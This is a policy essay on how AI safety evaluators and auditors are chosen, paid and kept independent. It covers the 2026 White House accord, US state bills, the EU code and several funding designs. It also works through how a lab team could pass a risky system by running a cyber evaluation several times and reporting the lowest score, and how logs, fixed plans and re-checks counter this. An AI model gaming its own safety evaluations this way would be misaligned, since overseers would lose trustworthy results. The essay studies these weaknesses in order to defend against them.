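President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its systems can do and how they behave, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

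The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
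| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is complying |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December date by signing a contract. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, which favours firms the companies already work with.

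Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One company might hire a firm to check controls that the firm helped design, or limit the assessment to questions the company expects to pass. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her firm would gain from the qualifications and accreditation she recommends. But the gaps she identifies are real, since nothing in the accord's published terms seems to stop Anthropic from naming Accenture, which sells services built around Claude, as its independent auditor.

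The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They may largely decide what their own auditors test unless someone else writes the rules first.

### What the new laws require

Most of the new American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these measures as of October 2026.

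Illinois has the strictest law. Under SB 315, large developers of the most advanced systems must undergo an annual outside audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but no state body licenses them, so developers will presumably choose and pay their own. The law's effect will depend heavily on what "financially independent" means. If it only bars auditors from owning shares, the arrangement will be close to the one in credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. If it also bars auditors from relying on developers' fees for income, someone else will have to fund the audits.

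California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show the state's Government Operations Agency that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. Evaluators that want to operate as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The public will be able to see who the auditors are, but the registration requirement does little about who pays them.

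An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay lists the bill as failed, but Kalkar and colleagues, writing later, list it as enacted.

Connecticut approved a pilot in May 2026 under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the certification as supporting evidence if someone sues them. Virginia is only studying the idea. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

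The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed audits twice a year by federally licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, which followed in July, would also require the largest developers to be assessed every six months. These developers would have to hire the IVOs themselves, choosing from those licensed through the Commerce Department.

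The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) defines independence more clearly. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test their most powerful systems, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company must not control their conclusions. However, the company still appoints them, and it can go without them if the system is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a system on its behalf.

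| Measure | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who picks and pays | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, not legally required | The developer | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Apparently the developer | "Financially independent" |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | The evaluator must satisfy a state agency |
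| Connecticut pilot | No | Typically the developer, from up to five IVOs | State approval |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal licence |
| EU code | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence |

Developers are also trying to influence what happens after an evaluation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold avoids overreaction to weak evidence. But it would also concentrate pressure on the judgment of whether a risk meets the threshold, because the company could continue if the finding fell just below it. Home appraisers face similar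 pressure over whether their valuation reaches the contract price.

### Five ways to choose and pay evaluators

| Design | Who picks the evaluator | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from a government list | The developer's fee |
| Pooled fund | A fund administrator | Mandatory fees from all developers |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer's premiums |
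| Audit standards | The developer, on standard terms | The developer's fee, at least at first |
| Government testing | A government agency | Mainly taxpayers |

### Licensed evaluators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets". Under this system, the government would decide how safe AI systems must be, license private regulators, and require developers to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield wrote *Regulatory Markets* with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

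Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than the labs do, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. They say private evaluators could keep up, and that competition would push these evaluators to find better methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a related proposal into model legislation and promotes it in the states. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, co-wrote *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), which argues against self-assessment.

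In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares an IVO's work to an independent crash test of a car, rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its promises. But a carmaker usually can't shop for a crash-test laboratory that will give it a better score. Certification is also voluntary in Fathom's version, so a developer that expects to fail can stay away. Fathom concedes part of this in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, writing that only governments can set minimum requirements for everyone.

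Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop developers from shopping for a favourable result. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw, and each of five licensed IVOs has a 90 percent chance of finding it. If an agency assigns one IVO, the system has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the developer can try all five and use any pass, the chance rises to 41 percent, assuming the IVOs' errors are independent. If stricter licensing raised each IVO's success rate to 97 percent, the developer would still have a 14 percent chance of getting a pass from one of the five, which is higher than the 10 percent chance with a single assigned IVO under the weaker standard. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they start would remove most of the advantage of shopping.

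The government could withdraw the licence of an IVO that is too lenient, but that threat works best when mistakes soon become visible. Evaluators of catastrophic risk could pass unsafe systems for years before an accident revealed their mistakes, just as rating agencies could give out too many AAA ratings while house prices were rising.

Attaching legal benefits to a passed evaluation could make lenient evaluators more attractive. Connecticut's certificate helps a company in court, which gives developers a reason to take part but also makes passing more valuable. Congress, by contrast, reduced the legal weight of credit ratings by removing them from many federal rules.

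The House discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without that protection, there might be few evaluators willing to accept the work, since one accident could bankrupt them. But the protection would also remove much of their financial reason to be careful.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose to take the choice of evaluators away from developers. Under their plan, a law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with larger fees for those whose systems need more work. A separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Another body would decide who qualifies as an IVO, and neither developers nor IVOs could help govern the fund.

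An IVO would bid for a job by submitting a plan with the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would first judge each bid on expertise and security, then compare prices only among those that were good enough. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

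The fund would pay when the IVO completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. Kalkar and colleagues also oppose paying more for each failure an evaluator finds, because that would replace a bias towards passing systems with a bias towards failing them. The administrator wouldn't see the findings. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use.

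The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors is the best evidence for this design, although it tested a central pool only in combination with random assignment, higher fees and re-checks. Kalkar and colleagues include something like the re-checks but replace random assignment with bids and a committee. This change should help match evaluators to difficult work, but it also lets the committee favour some evaluators. Evaluators might then try to please the committee instead of the developers.

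The precedents Kalkar and colleagues cite support separate parts of their plan. Public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees help fund reviews by a government agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. This separates the money from day-to-day control, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. In Britain, the financial regulator can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm pay, which is close to what Kalkar and colleagues want.

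An assigned evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration body decide disputes over access. They would also let IVOs report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. But most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet, and Congress rejected a simpler assignment system for credit ratings in 2010.

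The plan's four proposers all work with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company. Guaranteed funding for evaluators would benefit organisations like theirs, but that doesn't weaken the case for taking the choice of evaluator away from developers.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay argues that IVOs have the wrong incentives because developers would choose and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk.

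Suppose a developer has a 3 percent chance each year of an accident that costs $1 billion. An insurer must charge $30 million a year just to cover its expected losses. If the developer persuades the insurer that the chance is 1 percent, the premium falls to $10 million, and the insurer loses an average of $20 million a year. An IVO that accepted the same argument would still collect its fee.

Insurers also have reasons to reduce risk after they sell a policy. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices to monitor driving. An AI insurer could similarly require tests or lower premiums for customers with better safeguards.

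Relying on insurers would probably not work without legal liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. An insurer only pays for losses that its client owes, so a dangerous developer is cheap to insure if its victims can't win compensation.

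Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the main problem is that insurers can't see which AI systems their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making customers reduce it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.

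Insurers would therefore need evaluators too. An insurer has more reason than a developer to want an accurate evaluation, so the two designs could work well together. But having money at risk doesn't guarantee good judgment, as AIG's losses on mortgage CDOs showed.

The argument for insurance is weakest for the largest disasters. If an accident would cost $100 billion and the insurer has only $5 billion, the insurer can ignore 95 percent of the harm when it sets the premium. Trout (2024) proposes that governments cover disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. He acknowledges that even governments couldn't pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival. He works at the AI Underwriting Company, whose business depends on companies wanting their AI risks certified and insured.

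### Standards borrowed from financial audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers undergo audits of the whole company, including how it uses its systems internally and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

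They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't technically feasible yet. The labels would help outsiders more than a general warning about conflicts, because they show how much of the evidence the auditor checked.

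Standards for auditors could also limit equity, income from a single client and sales of other services. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company. They also point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. They would similarly bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. That rule would not cover Accenture's main conflict, because Accenture sells Claude-based services to other companies, not to Anthropic. To cover it, the rule would have to include any significant income that depends on the developer's success.

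A limit on income from one client, like the 10 percent limit for American rating agencies, is harder to apply. An evaluator paid only by the accord's six companies would get about 17 percent or more of its income from at least one of them. It could meet the 10 percent limit only if it had other customers or donors.

These standards could take effect sooner than a pooled fund, since developers and auditors could start using them without a new law. But the developer would still pay the auditor, so even an auditor with no shares, no consulting work and a clean record would have a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

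*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that could gain from demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. This conflict of interest should make readers more cautious about the paper's claim that private auditors can do this work than about its proposed limits on auditors' finances.

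### Testing by the government

A government laboratory doesn't need to win a developer's business, which solves the main problem with the issuer-pays system. It can also handle secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators may not be allowed to see.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that the vetting can take up to a month before a system's public release. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say whether it planned to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

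The main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI.

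The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story, *AP sources* (2026), under a headline about concerns over the centre's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

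The White House has legitimate reasons to be involved. It needs to know quickly if a system could help someone attack the country, and elected leaders are supposed to direct government agencies. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. But an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed has a stake in the findings. It could prefer a mild report on a company it supports or a harsh one on a company it is fighting with. An informal reporting line leaves fewer records of any pressure the White House applies, and outsiders can't check for bias in results that the centre doesn't publish.

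Political pressure could affect licensed private evaluators as well. The House discussion draft would let the testing centre license IVOs, and the FRONTIER AI Act would give that role to the Commerce Department. Under either proposal, an IVO could lose its licence for displeasing the administration, even if no developer had any say over its work.

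## What the cases share, and a design for an AI lab

Everyone who might choose or pay an AI evaluator, including the government, has some stake in what the evaluator finds. No single barrier removes that stake, so an AI lab needs to know which barriers have worked elsewhere and how people got around them.

| Separation | Where people tried it | What changed | Strength of the evidence | How people got round it |
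|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on contact | Home appraisals; stock research | Significantly more low appraisals, though values stayed inflated on average (Ding and Nakamura); bias down by up to 81% at the twelve settling banks (Larocque) | Moderate: both had comparison groups, but the banks also faced penalties and monitors | Appraisers still saw the contract price; Toys "R" Us questioned the analysts itself |
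| Pay rule | Stock research; accuracy pay in Gujarat | Reported pollution rose when accuracy pay began | Weak: other changes came at the same time | Bonuses from the whole firm's profits; fewer orders for strict appraisers |
| Reporting line | Surveillance staff at a rating agency; JPMorgan's risk managers | Surveillance staff made stricter and more accurate assumptions | Moderate: same model and same CDOs, but only one agency | Managers ignored warnings or raised the limits |
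| Third-party selection | Pollution audits in Gujarat | False reports of compliance down 80% (Duflo and colleagues) | Strong for the whole package, unknown for selection alone | Some false reporting continued |
| Third-party payment | Gujarat; ratings paid for by investors | The same 80% fall; S&P's ratings rose once issuers paid | Strong for the Gujarat package, moderate for ratings | Rating agencies switched to charging issuers |
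| Validation | Banks' risk models | No measured improvement | Weak: mostly single cases | JPMorgan's reviewers accepted a promise to fix the model later |
| Look-back review | Rating analysts who join a client | Unknown | None on the rule itself | Investors rely on the rating before the review |
| Disclosure | Stock research; coin-jar experiments | Fewer buy recommendations; worse advice in some experiments | Mixed | Banks could downgrade companies that weren't clients; advisers exaggerated more |

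Bias fell most in Gujarat and at the twelve banks. In both cases outsiders checked the work, and biased work could cost somebody money. The appraisal code mostly relied on lenders to check themselves, and it achieved less. Two successes are too few to prove that outside checks reduced the bias, but they suggest that a lab shouldn't expect much from a barrier that no outsider inspects.

People usually got round a barrier by using something it did not cover. Griffin and colleagues describe an example from credit ratings, where S&P and Moody's often disagreed considerably about how risky a CDO's assets were and how likely they were to default together, yet typically rated the same share of the CDO AAA. Both agencies made adjustments on top of their models, as one would expect if each was trying not to lose business to the other. Keeping salespeople away from the analysts would not have stopped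 those adjustments.

### Where AI differs from finance

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and few people are qualified to check them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together probably employed only a few hundred full-time safety evaluators. This makes it less effective to have a third party choose the evaluator, because a lottery among two or three qualified groups will often give a lab the one it would have chosen anyway. It also weakens limits on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues suggest these may have to be higher than the usual 10 or 15 percent. But having so few labs makes it easier to run a pooled fund or keep a public register of every evaluation a lab starts, so third-party payment and disclosure should be more practical than they are in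 finance.

Look-back reviews and pay tied to accuracy are weaker for AI, because both need a right answer to compare with. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaulted, and lenders learn what a house sold for. But a lab that adds safeguards after a model scores high on a bioweapons test may never find out whether the score was right.

A lab can get such an answer for behaviour that is common enough to count after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a team that publicly registered numerical predictions about GPT-5.4 Thinking and then compared them with data from its actual use. The team revised its predictions after the release but before any member had seen the outcomes, and it did not change the scoring rule. An evaluator's pay could depend on the accuracy of forecasts like these.

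Rare harms are much harder to test for. Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 100 or one in 200, and it answers 520 test prompts safely. That result shifts the odds towards the safer rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. For still rarer harms, an honest evaluator and a lenient one would almost always report the same clean result, and a re-check would confirm both reports.

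This makes skilled validation more valuable than it is in finance. In another of Kaur's examples, an expert attack succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 safe answers in the one-in-1,000 case. But such experts are hard to find, and the 90 and 10 percent figures are illustrative rather than measured.

AI tests also go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. At that pace, a lab would release three major systems between the annual audits that Illinois will require. This weakens validation of a single system, as well as outside selection if each new evaluator needs months to learn how the lab works. Gomez and colleagues argue that findings about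 who can stop a release stay valid longest and that findings about the model itself lose their value fastest. Reporting lines are therefore more useful than they look, because a lab can set them up once and use them for every system.

An appraiser can value a house without the owner's help, but an AI evaluator often needs the lab to supply the system, the tools and an explanation of how they work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hugging Face investigation, in which the evaluators had too little of this support. They could not query the system involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

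A ban on contact would therefore do more damage in AI than in stock research. Evaluators also have more to fear from the lab, which can withdraw their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models may also face legal threats. Disclosure can help if it covers a lab's refusals to share information. Charnock and colleagues want labs to grant requests for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to give the evaluator that reason. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without adequate justification, which would remove much of the benefit of hiding something.

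Regulators could stop a bank from tying an analyst's pay to banking fees because the fees were separate from the salary. Lab staff receive much of their pay in shares whose value depends on future products, so banning only launch bonuses would leave most of the incentive in place. Many qualified outside evaluators have a similar conflict because they used to work at a lab and still own its shares, which they often can't sell at short notice if the lab is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Widespread share ownership makes outside validation more important, because it is hard to find anyone inside the lab without a stake.

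### One release decision

Suppose a lab tests whether a new system can break into computer networks. Under the lab's policy, a system that scores 20 percent or more needs expensive extra safeguards before release. This system's true average is 22 percent, so it needs the safeguards, but its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points.

That much variation is realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of AI model, software and settings ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each combination's scores had a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and scores varied even at the setting that should in theory make a system's answers repeatable. A test with a quarter as many tasks would have about twice the spread, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 3 points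 on 125.

A single run falls below the limit about 25 percent of the time. If the team is allowed to run the test four times and report the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to 69 percent, and the reported score averages about 19 percent. The team can do this without inventing any numbers, and may sincerely believe that the higher runs were flukes or had technical faults, since it has little reason to look for faults in the lowest one.

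The lab could prevent this by fixing the test plan beforehand, including the number of runs and how to combine them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes a question about whether there is a public plan with a verifiable date from before the evaluation existed. A plan for one run brings the chance of a wrongful pass back to 25 percent. A plan to average four runs cuts it to 9 percent and needs no more computing than the team was already using. The lab could instead require all four runs to be below 20 percent, which this system would almost never manage. But that rule would also hold back 69 percent of systems whose true average was a safe 18 percent.

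A fixed plan makes it harder for testers to adapt if they discover a better method halfway through, or a fault that ruins a run. The lab could allow changes if the team records them before anyone sees the scores, as the GPT-5.4 researchers did, and could publish any extra tests separately. But a team could still run the test privately before registering the plan, or register a plan for a weak test that most dangerous systems would pass.

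Reporting every run removes the benefit of private attempts, because readers can average the scores themselves. The drawback is mostly the computing time required. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, found that detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version.

The agents were even harder to tell apart, and ranking them on a single model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The release decision takes fewer runs. Averaging seven brings the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5 percent, although that would take 25 runs if the system's true average were 21 percent.

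The rule fails if the team can decide what counts as a run. The team might call an attempt a rehearsal, or test several slightly different versions of the system and report only one. Singh and colleagues found on a real leaderboard that submitting several variants could raise the best score even when the underlying models were identical. Outsiders can't correct for this afterwards. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know how many hidden attempts there were, and that related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so a correction that assumes independent errors will be wrong. The computers that run the test should therefore record every attempt automatically in a log the team can't edit.

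Somebody outside the product line then has to read the log, because a validator who sees only the final report will find a real score of about 19 percent and a sound method. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes giving this kind of work to a department that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The department could also take complaints from whistleblowers. Gomez and colleagues would keep its staff separate from the product and safety teams and free of incentives tied to launches. They favour a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor inside the lab brings in outside specialists and controls what those specialists may see.

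Gomez and colleagues say that auditing the tests themselves is the most expensive kind of internal audit, because it needs scarce experts and can delay a release. A cheaper audit of policies and committees could miss the discarded runs. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but left known security flaws unpatched before its 2017 data breach. The lab may also have to recruit auditors from its own safety team, and those auditors would need to wait before reviewing tests they helped design.

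An internal validator can block a release that executives want only if the lab gives it that power. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit department, and Brundage and colleagues consider such departments too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders on their own.

Changing how evaluators are paid would reduce the temptation to discard high scores. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who may have to raise an alarm shouldn't lose large sums by doing so. The strongest objection it quotes is that a warning is more credible from an evaluator who owns shares, because giving it costs them money. The post replies that a company should act on the estimated risk whether or not the evaluator lost money by reporting it. The reply is convincing for this release decision, since a score of 22 percent should trigger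 the safeguards no matter who reports it.

A lab could afford to pay a small group of evaluators entirely in cash. One commenter on the post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity for 50 evaluators earning $850,000 each would cost about $28 million a year in cash, and the lab would keep the shares it would otherwise give them. The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and staff might become more reluctant to move into or out of the role.

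Paying evaluators in cash doesn't change the 25 percent chance that a single honest run passes by luck. Evaluators may still own shares from earlier years, hope for promotion or want to please colleagues. The executives who make the final decision would keep their shares unless the rule covered them too.

An outside group could also re-check a random sample of the lab's tests. Suppose it repeats one test in five, ten times each, without telling the lab beforehand which ones. If it chose this test, its average would be above the limit about 98 percent of the time. An honest team's scores should be above the outsiders' average as often as below it, but if a team always reports the lowest of four runs, its scores would be about 3 points too low on average. After ten re-checks, which would take about 50 of the lab's tests, luck would be unlikely to explain such a gap.

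The outsiders must choose which tests to re-check from all the lab's tests, including those that systems failed. If they re-check only the passes, even an honest team that runs each test once will seem biased. This is because when this system happens to pass on a single run, its score averages about 18 percent, nearly 4 points below the true figure.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months. Repeating one test should cost less, but the outsiders would still need secure access and enough computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest doing sensitive work at the lab's offices and list unannounced visits as an option. A re-check can't reverse harm that happens before it finishes. It will also repeat any weakness in the original test, and the outsiders need some way to confirm that the lab gave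 them the system it plans to release.

For this decision, the fixed plan and the complete log do the most for the least money, because together they stop the team from choosing its favourite run. The validator and the re-checks make it harder to cheat on the plan or the log, and cash pay gives the team less reason to try. A lab could adopt the plan and the log immediately and add the others as it hires people.

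Even with all five measures, executives could see the score of 22 percent and raise the limit to 25. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and having the lab publish which recommendations it will follow. The lab could also let executives tighten a limit at any time but loosen one only for later systems. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have applied its narrower security standard to the system it released eight days after the change.
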